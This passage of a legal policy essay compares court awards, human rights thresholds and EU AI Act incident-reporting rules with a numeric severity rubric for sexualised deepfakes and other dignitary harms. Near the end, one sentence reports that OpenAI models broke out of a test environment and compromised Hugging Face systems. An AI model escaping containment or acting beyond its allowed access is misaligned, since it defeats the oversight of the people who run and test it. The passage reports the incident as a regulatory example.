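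One of the eight, the BBC executive Alan Yentob, received £85,000 even though the papers had never published a story based on his messages. His case shows that an English court can award a large sum for a violation that never led to publication. But Yentob knew about the violation by the time he sued, and the reporters had heard real secrets, whereas the man in Case A learns nothing true about the woman.

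Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, argues that this last difference shouldn't matter. Under the English tort of misuse of private information, courts have protected people against false stories as well as true ones, and in one case blocked a novella that put a thinly disguised couple into sexual scenes. She reasons that it would be odd to protect people from invented text but not from invented pictures, which are usually more intrusive. English courts have repeatedly refused to recognise a free-standing right to one's own image, but they quote European case law that treats control of one's image as essential to personal development. A claimant still needs a reasonable expectation of privacy, and judges consider the effect on the claimant when deciding whether she has one. In Case A there is no effect, so the claimant would have to rely on the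 missing consent and the demeaning content.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to award compensation for loss of control over personal data alone. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, had sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. He sought a uniform sum for each user's loss of control and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total. The court held that the data protection law of the time gave compensation only for material damage or distress, and that a court would have to look at what had happened to each user. It did not apply *Gulati*, which concerned a different tort.

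Together, these two cases favour people with serious individual accounts of harm over large groups with weak ones. This is roughly the reverse of the privacy column in the Delphi rubric, where severity rises with the number of victims.

### South Africa and Scotland

South African and Scottish courts inherited the *actio iniuriarum* from Roman law. This claim covers wrongs against a person's body, dignity or reputation, even if the person suffered no material loss. The defendant must usually have acted intentionally.

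A South African case, *Le Roux v Dey* (2011), closely resembles Case B. A schoolboy pasted the faces of his principal and deputy principal onto a picture of two naked men sitting in a sexual pose, and the picture spread through the school. The deputy principal, Louis Dey, sued three boys. The Constitutional Court ordered them to apologise and to pay him R25,000 (about $3,600 then), down from R45,000 in the lower courts. Most of the judges treated the picture as defamation, but two thought it attacked his dignity without making anyone think less of him. The defendants' age probably kept the sum low.

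In claims for insult to dignity, South African courts ask whether the claimant felt insulted and whether a reasonable person would have. The woman in Case A does not meet the first requirement until she finds out what happened.

Scottish courts rarely hear such claims. In one, *Stevens v Yorkhill NHS Trust* (2006), a mother sued after a hospital removed and kept her dead baby's organs without permission. The judge accepted that this could be a wrong against the mother's feelings. The same reasoning could help the son who finds an obscene chatbot imitating his dead mother, and it would treat him as the victim.

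### Non-material damage in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage". In C-300/21, the leading case on non-material damage, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people liked, and it assigned one man a strong affinity with a party he found offensive. It never passed the guess on. He said he was upset and felt exposed, and he asked for €1,000.

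In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove some actual damage, so a violation that had no effect on them doesn't qualify. It also held that national courts can't reject a claim because the damage is too slight.

In 2023 the Court ruled that fear of future misuse of data can count as damage. In 2024 it held that non-material damage from a data breach is not, by its nature, less significant than physical injury. A severity scale whose intangible columns start lower than its physical ones would conflict with that principle, though the ruling concerns how judges set compensation and doesn't address risk scores. The Court has also accepted that an apology can sometimes be sufficient compensation, in a Latvian case where a consumer agency had published a video with a character imitating a well-known journalist without his consent.

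In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage, without any misuse of the data or special anxiety. The claimant was one of about 533 million Facebook users whose data strangers had harvested. The court suggested about €100 where loss of control was the only harm. The data consisted of things like a phone number linked to a name, so an intimate deepfake would presumably justify a larger award.

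The GDPR may well not apply in Case A, because it exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, and the man kept the file private on his laptop. The exemption almost certainly wouldn't cover sending the fake to 200 colleagues.

### Federal claims over intimate images

Since 2022, US federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent, for either actual losses or a fixed $150,000. This right covers authentic images but not AI-made ones, according to *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes* by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group.

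The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would extend the claim to sexually explicit deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the person shown could sue anyone who knowingly made the fake, shared it, asked for it and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence, and the ten-year time limit would run from discovery.

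Because the bill's list includes making such pictures, it would cover Case A as soon as the woman learned of the picture. *TransUnion* would then be an obstacle, since the claim belongs in federal court and the picture was never shared. She could argue that her distress on finding out is a concrete harm, or that sexual exploitation resembles the old torts more closely than a faulty credit file does. No court has had to decide this yet.

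The House hasn't voted on the DEFIANCE Act. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start over if the House doesn't act before its December break.

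### Suits against xAI

In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok edited photographs of many people into sexual images. Several of those people have sued, but none of the suits had produced a damages award by late November, so they only show what plaintiffs claim and which legal rules they think will work.

The broadest suit is a proposed class action in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the first plaintiff said that an altered bikini picture of her stayed visible for three days, and that she suffered severe distress and missed work while trying to get it removed. Her lawyers pleaded product defects, negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition. They did not plead the classic dignitary torts, probably because those mostly concern what one person deliberately does to another, while a product defect claim targets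 the company directly.

Four plaintiffs now use pseudonyms, including a man who had posted a shirtless photo, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The fourth learned of her images after police arrested her father, who she says had used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Grok didn't post these on X, so her case is the closest of the four to Case A. The judge refused the company's requests to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Separate suits concern images of children. One is a class action from March, and in August a Wyoming woman joined a suit over thousands of images that she says Grok made from a childhood photo, according to Mullick's *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (2026).

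Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued on November 18 over harms that go beyond sexual exposure. She alleges that Grok removed her hijab as well as her clothes and wrote a racial slur on her forehead. One of her claims relies on a California law about sexually explicit images, which allows damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 with malice. A fake that removed only the hijab, or added only the slur, would probably fall outside that law, so she would have to prove negligence or severe distress.

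She also argues that Grok made the pictures and that users only asked for them. This matters because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. Her allegations are unproven.

In England, Asato is suing under the law on misuse of private information and data protection. She seeks aggravated damages, which compensate for a defendant's insulting behaviour. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), one video in her claim shows a group of men assaulting her, with details that no user had requested. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has denied liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). If the case reaches judgment, it could show whether English judges will extend *Gulati* to fakes.

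### Cases A and B under these rules

In the table, the woman sues the man who made the fake, even in Case A, where she is assumed to have learned enough to do so. The answers are predictions, and a good lawyer could contest several of them.

| Rule | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive battery (US) | No, he never touches her | No |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress (US) | No, unless finding out distresses her severely | Only if a jury finds her distress severe |
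| Libel (US) | No, nobody else sees it | Yes, if colleagues take it for real |
| Misuse of private information (England) | Arguable | Probably |
| *Actio iniuriarum* (South Africa) | Not before she finds out | Yes |
| GDPR (EU) | Probably not, because of the household exemption | Probably |
| 2022 federal claim (US) | No | Probably not, because the image is fake |
| DEFIANCE Act, if it passes | Yes on its text, but standing is doubtful | Yes, $150,000 |

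Case B succeeds under most of the rules outside the United States. In the US, the outcome depends on details such as whether anyone believed the picture. Case A mostly fails. Almost every legal system described here has some claim for injuries without material loss, so lawmakers and judges think such injuries are real, but they are far less willing to compensate an injury that nobody has noticed.

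### Comparing awards with the severity table

The Delphi rubric has a financial column, so each award can be rated as if it were an ordinary financial loss, first for one victim and then for a million.

| Award or fixed sum | Per victim | Level for one victim | Level for a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal damages, *Carey* | $1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Lost control of data, German Federal Court | €100 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
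| California statute, minimum | $1,500 | 1 | 4 |
| *Le Roux v Dey* | About $3,600 | 1 | 4 |
| Alan Yentob in *Gulati* | £85,000 | 2 | 5 |
| DEFIANCE Act | $150,000 | 2 | 5 |

Applied literally, the rubric gave Case B, with one victim, a 2 or 3 and Case C, with a million, a 3 or 4. For one victim, the rubric rates the harm at least as severely as courts and legislators do. For a million, several of the awards suggest a higher level than the rubric allows, so the trade-off rate seems to get worse as the number of victims grows.

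The financial column is a poor basis for comparison, though, because it gives money so much weight relative to lives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million. At that rate, a million payments of $150,000 equal about 11,000 deaths, which is level 4, and a million payments of $1,500 equal about 110 deaths, near the border between levels 3 and 4. Those levels match the rubric's range for Case C. Tort awards therefore suggest that the rubric underweights mass dignitary harm relative to financial loss, but give little reason to think it underweights such harm relative to death.

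Even this is more than the numbers can safely bear. Legislators set statutory damages partly to deter people and to make a small lawsuit worth a lawyer's time. Awards also don't compare well across different kinds of case. English law fixes the sum that close relatives get for their grief over a wrongful death, and in 2020 the government set it at £15,120. Yentob's award was more than five times that, and nobody thinks that hacking his voicemail was worse than killing someone's child. (The Mirror's publisher complained on appeal that the hacking awards were out of proportion to those for physical injuries, and lost.)

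Most of the claimants in *Gulati* were well known, and the Grok claimants include a politician, the founder of a media company and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. St. Clair's experience might deter others from suing. xAI countersued her for breaking its terms of service, which she discussed with Fortune (2026), and by July a judge had refused to pause the transfer of her case from New York to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). Women without money or a public profile may be willing to sue only if a court protects their names. The judge in the California class action did so, finding the plaintiffs' fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

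Lawyers also prefer defendants who can pay. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against an ex-boyfriend who had posted real intimate pictures of her. He never came to court, and her lawyer didn't expect to collect. Many victims in her position would find no lawyer to take the case, so their injuries would not appear in the record of awards.

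## Human rights law and severity methods based on it

A victim whose abuser can't pay may still have a claim against her own government, because a country can breach the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to protect people from each other. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 countries in the Convention. The Court has long described respect for dignity as part of the Convention's essence, though the word "dignity" doesn't appear in the Convention's main text. The EU's separate Charter of Fundamental Rights opens by declaring dignity inviolable.

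The European Court of Human Rights also rejects complaints about injuries it considers too slight. Its thresholds don't depend on a number of deaths or a sum of money, so they are useful to compare with those in SB 53 and the company frameworks.

### One slap in a police station

Article 3 of the Convention forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions, even in wartime. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police officers had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they hoped the boy he had taken was still alive. The Court found this to be inhuman treatment, even though the officers never carried out the threat and were trying to save the boy. Natasa Mavronicola's case note *Bouyid v Belgium* describes Article 3 as immune to trade-offs.

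Because the rule has no exceptions, the Court requires treatment to reach a minimum level of severity. Otherwise every insult from an official would breach the rule. Under the Court's standard wording, repeated in *Gäfgen*, the minimum depends on all the circumstances, such as how long the treatment lasted, its physical or mental effects and sometimes the victim's sex, age and health. Treatment can be degrading without leaving any injury. In a 1978 case about a boy sentenced to a birching on the Isle of Man, the Court said it could be enough that victims are humiliated in their own eyes.

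*Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) was the hardest test of the minimum. Two brothers, one of them a juvenile, were at a Brussels police station on separate occasions. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Swiss organisation, an officer each time lost his temper at the young man's disrespectful behaviour and slapped him once in the face. In 2013 seven judges unanimously found that this was not degrading treatment. In 2015 the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases, overruled them by 14 votes to 3 and awarded each brother €5,000.

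The Court's guide, *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium*, states the new principle that any physical force against someone in custody or facing police officers diminishes their dignity and breaches Article 3, unless their own conduct made it strictly necessary. The majority accepted that a single unplanned slap may have no serious or lasting effect, but thought it could still humiliate, particularly when it comes from an officer who has the victim in his power.

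They also gave weight to the slap having landed on the face, because the face expresses a person's individuality and social identity. Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog whose contributors had submitted arguments in the case, called this passage a curious addition. The passage may be relevant to sexualised deepfakes, because the face makes the image a picture of a particular woman even if the body is someone else's.

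The three dissenting judges called the slaps unacceptable but would have kept them below the minimum, because each was isolated, thoughtless and without long-term effects. They feared that the majority had set an unrealistic standard, according to the judgment on the legal database Lexploria. Mavronicola defends the majority against this criticism. But the dissenters have a practical point, because if an absolute ban covers slaps, judges may become more tempted to find exceptions to it, and those exceptions would harm people who face worse treatment.

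In the Delphi rubric of Saeri and colleagues, a slap scores 1 for both physical harm and human rights. The Grand Chamber found that the same slap breached one of the few absolute rights in the Convention. The ruling shows that experienced judges placed a brief humiliation well above "negligible" even though it had no material consequences. However, the €5,000 award was modest, and a slap is not as bad as torture, which breaches the same article.

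*Bouyid* created the kind of severity floor discussed earlier, but only for people in the power of state officers. The man in Cases A and B has no such power over his colleague, so the decision supports a floor for deepfakes only by analogy. A closer case would be prison officers using a nudification app on a detainee's photograph and sharing the result around the wing. Even then, the judges would have to extend the principle, because it refers to physical force.

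### Private life and online abuse

Complaints about images usually fall under Article 8, the right to respect for private life. The Court's main decision on how serious an interference must be is *Denisov v. Ukraine* (2018). Ukrainian authorities had removed Anatoliy Denisov as president of a court of appeal in Kyiv but let him stay on as an ordinary judge, and he complained that this damaged his career and reputation.

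A summary of *Denisov v. Ukraine* explains that the Grand Chamber distinguished two ways an employment dispute can involve private life. Under the reason-based approach, the judges look at why the authorities acted. Britain's armed forces, for example, used to dismiss people for being gay, and that reason was itself an intrusion into their private lives. Under the consequence-based approach, the applicant must prove that the measure had very serious effects on his private life. Only the consequence-based approach was open to Denisov, and his private-life complaint failed, although he won a separate complaint that the body reviewing his dismissal wasn't impartial.

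A severity scale of deaths, injuries and losses allows only the consequence-based route. That route would fail for the woman in Case A, because she could not prove any consequence. If a similar reason-based route were open to her, she could point out that the man chose her in order to sexualise her. The judges designed both approaches for employment disputes, so applying them here is an analogy, not a prediction of how they would decide.

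Two older cases are better evidence on Case A. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a photographer at a private clinic took pictures of a newborn boy without his parents' consent, and the clinic refused to hand over the negatives. Nobody had published the pictures, and the day-old baby could not have felt embarrassed. The Court still found a breach of the boy's right to private life, reasoning that control over one's image includes the right to object when someone records or keeps it.

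*Söderman v. Sweden* (2013) concerned a 14-year-old girl who found that her stepfather had hidden a running camera in the bathroom. Her mother burned the film before anyone watched it. The Swedish courts acquitted the stepfather because covert filming wasn't then a crime. The Grand Chamber held that Sweden had failed to protect the girl and awarded her €10,000.

The bathroom film is close to Case A after discovery, since a man tried to obtain a sexual image for himself and nobody else saw it. But both applicants were children, and both cases involved a real camera. A defender of the sceptic's view could say that the photographer and the stepfather each took something from a child, a record of how the child looked, while the maker of a fake learns nothing.

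Two more recent judgments concern online abuse by former partners. According to Voorhoof (2021), in *European Court of Human Rights*, Valeriya Volodina's ex-partner set up fake profiles in her name, published her intimate photographs, tracked her movements and sent her death threats over social media. The abuse lasted at least three years. The police opened a criminal investigation only in March 2018, and more fake profiles with her photographs appeared that year (*Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)*, 2021). The police interviewed people, examined phones and consulted a social media expert, but the time limit for prosecution ran out.

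Russia had laws under which it could have prosecuted the man, so the judges focused on what officials had failed to do. Officials had investigated ineffectively and, according to *Cyberviolence against a woman by her partner*, had never considered what would protect Volodina from further abuse. In a 2019 judgment on the same man's violence, the Court had already said that publishing the photographs "undermined her dignity". The Court awarded her €7,500 in the 2021 judgment, compared with €20,000 in the 2019 one, which covered physical attacks and Russia's failure to legislate against domestic violence.

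In *M.Ș.D. v. Romania* (2024), the criminal law itself was inadequate. The applicant was 18 in 2016, when her short relationship with a 20-year-old man ended. According to Romania Insider's *ECHR condemns Romania for failing to sanction man who shared intimate images* (2024), he sent intimate photographs of her to her family and her brother's friends from accounts that imitated those of her own friends. Her complaint also covered pictures and personal details on escort websites. International IDEA's *European court finds rights violation in online harassment case* (2024) reports that the Romanian authorities said they couldn't apply the offence of invading privacy because she had sent him the photographs willingly. In 2018 she complained that a police officer had tried to talk her into dropping the matter.

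The Court found that Romania had breached Article 8 because its criminal law hadn't protected her and because the investigation was slow and incomplete. It awarded her compensation for financial as well as non-financial loss. According to a commentary on Strasbourg Observers, this case law establishes that sharing intimate images without consent is a serious violation of Article 8.

Neither case involved only a dignitary injury, since Volodina was also being stalked and threatened with death and M.Ș.D. had financial losses. The images were real, so the judges did not have to decide how much it matters if an image is fake. But they treated the violation and the humiliation as part of the wrong, and neither finding depended on a diagnosis or a lost job.

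The Court can also find that a representational harm, such as a degrading depiction, is not serious enough to affect a person's private life. In earlier cases it had accepted that stereotyping can affect group members' sense of worth once it reaches a certain level. *Yevstifeyev and Others v. Russia* (2024), decided on the same day as *M.Ș.D.*, concerned a video that stereotyped LGBTI people. The video parodied a campaign advert and appeared shortly before a national vote on Russia's constitution. Given that context, the Court held that the video was political satire and did not reach the level needed to affect the private lives of individual members of the group.

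A complaint can pass the Article 8 seriousness threshold and still fail. In *Toth and Crișan v. Romania* (2025), two police officers complained about a Facebook post that showed their photograph and named one of them. The Court found the attack serious enough for Article 8 to apply, but decided that the Romanian courts had properly balanced the officers' rights against free speech. A risk scorer who borrowed the Court's thresholds would need to account for the fact that they only determine which complaints get a full examination.

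Awards from the European Court of Human Rights are no better as trade-off rates than tort awards. They are generally low, and the judges take the country's economy into account, so they may consider an injury about equally severe when they award €7,500 against Russia and €10,000 against Sweden.

### When dignity rules out counting

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further than the European Court of Human Rights in refusing to weigh dignity against other goods. After the September 11 attacks, and after a man in a stolen motor glider threatened to crash into a Frankfurt skyscraper in 2003, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if nothing else could stop the hijackers from using it to kill people.

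In February 2006 the court struck this power down, partly because the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way. The court also found that the power violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, because by shooting down the plane the state would use innocent passengers and crew as mere objects to save people on the ground.

The judges held that a life has the same protection however long it is likely to last, in answer to supporters of the law who argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. They found it unrealistic to say that people accept this risk by boarding a plane, and they doubted that a minister could know enough in the time available. In their view, shooting down a plane with only the hijackers on board would not violate the hijackers' dignity, because they would be answering for their own choices.

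Extending this reasoning literally, to forbid any table in which enough humiliations equal one death, would go too far. The judgment limits what a state may do to people, and a ministry that spends more on a risk with more victims doesn't treat anyone as an object. Governments have to decide whether to hire another investigator for image abuse or another inspector for gas boilers, and they can reasonably consider numbers.

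The ruling is more relevant to what a company or government does to people to prevent a harm. Suppose a developer argued that it should leave its image model able to undress photographs of strangers, because testing showed that the filter also blocked some useful medical pictures. On a trade-off rate, enough medical benefit would outweigh the fakes. Under the German approach, the developer would first have to explain why it may use the strangers in this way. (Private companies aren't bound by dignity as directly as the German state is.)

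German and Strasbourg judges therefore apply absolute rights in a similar way. A complaint must be serious enough to qualify, and once it does, they don't weigh it against competing benefits. The Delphi rubric has no such threshold, and any harm can be outweighed.

### The UN's test for companies

Companies can't work entirely with absolute bans, because they have many problems and limited staff. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for what companies should do about their effects on people's rights. When a company can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe effects. It judges severity in three ways:

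- **Scale** is how grave the effect is for the person concerned.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects.
- **Irremediable character** is how far nobody can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, an effect needs only one of these features to be severe. A grave injury to one person is enough, so the test has no cap like the one in the Delphi rubric's privacy column. The principles also make severity relative, since a company ranks its problems against each other, not against a world scale. A sexual deepfake might rank first at a photo app and much lower at a mining company with deadly tunnels. The mining company would still have to deal with it eventually, because severity decides the order in which a company addresses its problems, whereas a catastrophic threshold excludes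 any harm below it.

Taking remediability into account supports a higher severity ranking for dignitary harm. If a chatbot's error costs a customer $10,000, the company can repay her with interest, and she is roughly where she started. The woman in Case B can't get back to where she started, so the principles give a reason to rank her case above a financial loss that would sit near it on the Delphi table.

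Case A is harder. If the man deletes the file and nobody else has seen it, there may be little left to repair. But someone who follows Kirkpatrick would say that deleting the file doesn't give the woman back the decision the man took from her.

### HUDERIA's levels of gravity

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors look at scale, scope and reversibility, as under the UN principles, and also at probability. The guidance leaves much of the detail to supporting material.

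The 2022 proposal from which HUDERIA grew, the assurance framework mentioned earlier for its question about humiliation, is more explicit. It has four levels of gravity, in paraphrase:

1. **Moderate or minor:** interference with rights that doesn't degrade anyone's dignity, autonomy or integrity, even temporarily.
2. **Serious:** interference that degrades them temporarily.
3. **Critical:** interference that degrades them significantly and for a long time.
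4. **Catastrophic:** loss of life or liberty, irreversible injury to someone's physical, psychological or moral integrity, or the ruin of whole communities.

These definitions name dignity directly and don't require a material consequence. An act that degrades a person even briefly has a gravity of at least 2 out of 4. Unlike the previous severity floor, this one doesn't depend on who committed the act.

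The assessor then adds points for the number of people affected: 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. The total is the severity, and adding 1 to 4 points for likelihood gives the final score. The table shows the three cases under the UN test and the 2022 formula, with a single death for comparison. As with the earlier scores, other raters could disagree.

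| | Case A | Case B | Case C | One death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN: scale | Disputed | Grave | Grave for each victim | Grave |
| UN: scope | 1 person | 1 person | 1 million people | 1 person |
| UN: can anyone put it right? | Largely, by deleting the file | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| **UN: severe?** | **Arguable** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| 2022 formula: gravity | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
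| 2022 formula: points for numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **2022 formula: severity** | **1.5 to 3.5** | **2.5 to 4.5** | **3.5 to 5.5** | **4.5** |

For Case A, a rater who thinks people can't be degraded without some effect on their life or standing would choose the lowest score. A rater who thinks the picture itself degrades the person it shows would choose 2 if the man is likely to delete it soon and 3 if he keeps it.

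Case B could be level 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether the degradation is temporary, enduring or irreversible. A rater who expects the colleagues to lose interest within a month would choose 2. A rater who thinks they will picture the fake every time she gives a presentation would choose 3 or 4. Nobody can know how long the degradation will last when the fake first appears, but that is when the company has to decide how urgently to respond.

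The formula depends mostly on how deep an injury is and very little on how many people suffer it, which is the opposite flaw to that of the Delphi rubric's privacy column. A million victims add only one point more than a single victim, so Case C at its lowest score ranks below one death, and 10,000 deaths get the same severity as one. A company that used both methods would learn more from where they disagree than from either score alone.

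### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The UN principles and HUDERIA are guidance. The EU AI Act attaches a legal duty to its list of severe outcomes: providers of certain AI systems must report a "serious incident" to the authorities. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four things:

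- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third item puts rights violations in the same list as deaths. It sets no threshold and, unlike every other item, does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover an AI system that unlawfully degraded a single person, regardless of what happened to her afterwards.

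The Commission, by contrast, reads the duty as requiring providers to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale". It argues that the duty concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports they had no need to act on. None of its examples concerns humiliation or sexual imagery. They are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from certain regions, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

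It is reasonable to worry about too many trivial reports, because data protection law alone produces many small infringements, and an official who has to read 10,000 notices about missing consent forms may overlook an important one. But the Commission could have filtered reports by gravity. Its footnotes quote the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of a serious AI incident, which includes "a serious violation of human rights" and doesn't mention scale. Under that wording, authorities could still receive reports of a grave violation with one victim.

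The effect is clearest in comparison with the guidance on property. Damage to property counts as serious if it makes the thing unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also wants providers to consider the scale and scope of any harm and its monetary value, so damage to one cheap item probably wouldn't be enough. But the provider of an AI system that runs a heating network might have to report that the system had ruined one expensive boiler. If exam-monitoring software displayed a racial slur beside a student's face in front of her class, the incident would fall outside the rule because it affected only one person. It would count as serious harm to health if she developed a psychological illness that stopped her from functioning day to day.

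According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a final version was due after the consultation closed on November 7, 2025, so the Commission may word the limit differently in that version. Legislators left the definition unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

#### Which systems the duty covers

The reporting duty in Article 73 (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*) applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, but 10 if someone has died and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement is a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states.

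A tool for making sexual deepfakes isn't on the high-risk list, so Cases A, B and C wouldn't trigger the duty. Legislators instead banned such tools, effective December 2, 2026. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe the tools as a severe risk to human dignity.

For AI in medical devices, and for some high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, the rights item is the only one that providers must report under Article 73. A patient's death would still be reported under medical device law. But if a diagnostic system printed a degrading label on one patient's file, the provider would not have to report it under the AI Act, on the Commission's reading.

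Article 73 formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027 at the earliest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, it is doubtful whether providers have any high-risk systems to report on. Once the rules apply, some companies will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including those that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

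#### General-purpose models

Under a separate duty in Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as having systemic risk, must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how, and its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

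Signatories promise a first report within these periods after they learn that their model was involved:

| Outcome | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 |

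The deadlines reflect how quickly officials can do something useful, not how severe the harm is, so a power cut can have a shorter deadline than a death without being worse. Rights infringements have the same deadline as serious physical injury, which is a better position than any scale discussed so far gives them.

The code doesn't repeat the "large scale" condition, and the Commission says its draft guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models. On the wording alone, Case B could be a serious incident if the man used one of these models and someone broke EU law meant to protect the woman's rights. Data protection law is an obvious candidate, since he sent the picture to 200 people. A provider could reply that the Commission would apply the same narrow reading here, and nobody can rule that out until the AI Office takes a position. Case A would go unnoticed unless the provider's monitoring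 caught the request.

Providers have begun to use the channel to report other kinds of incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. They argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the limits of the reporting duty are unclear for a large cyberattack, they are unlikely to be clearer for a humiliating picture.

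### Whose judgement sets the level

Critics of rights-based methods can point to the table above, where the same facts in Case B produce a gravity of 2, 3 or 4. Words like "enduring" and "significantly" leave the level to the assessor, who often works for the company whose product is under assessment and knows that a 4 would delay the launch. The AI Act has a similar problem. Several terms in its definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). By contrast, two assessors who apply "1 to 99 casualties" to the same accident will almost always agree.

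The reply is that numerical scales involve just as much judgement, but fewer people make it, and they make it earlier. When Saeri and colleagues started level 2 of the human rights column at thousands of people, they fixed the score for every case with a single victim before any expert had rated one. The raters' agreement about Case B in that column shows only that they can all apply a numerical threshold.

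Vague words such as "enduring" make it easier to score a humiliation fairly, but they also make unfair scores harder to notice. The Delphi rubric's anchors are public, so anyone can work out the trade-off rates they imply and object to them. Nobody can do that with "enduring" until they have seen how assessors use it, and companies don't usually publish their assessments.

Courts make vague words more predictable by publishing their reasons and following earlier decisions. The text of Article 3 is as open as it was in 1950, but since *Bouyid* a Belgian police officer can know in advance that an unnecessary slap breaches it. This process is slow and expensive, and judges don't always reach the same conclusion, as in 2013, when seven judges unanimously decided the opposite in the same case.

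An assessment method could borrow the technique with less effort by attaching decided cases to its severity levels. The clinic's negatives in *Reklos* might illustrate one level, the bathroom film in *Söderman* the next, and the photographs sent to M.Ș.D.'s family the one above that. Assessors would still have to decide whether a new fake is more like the film or the photographs, and some would get it wrong. But they would be comparing one privacy violation with another, without first converting the harm into dollars.

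## Surveys of how serious people think these harms are

Judges, legislators and risk specialists set all the levels and awards described so far. Researchers have also surveyed ordinary people about how bad these harms are, mostly using sexualised deepfakes as the example. Respondents tend to rate the deepfakes as very harmful, even when they are labelled as fake. But few surveys had people compare a deepfake with a material harm such as fraud, and without that comparison nobody can work out the public's trade-off rate between the two.

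All the ratings below also date from before January 2026, when Grok's sexual images made headlines. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of those images, relied on a 2024 survey for public attitudes in its review of earlier research.

### Whether it matters that the picture is fake

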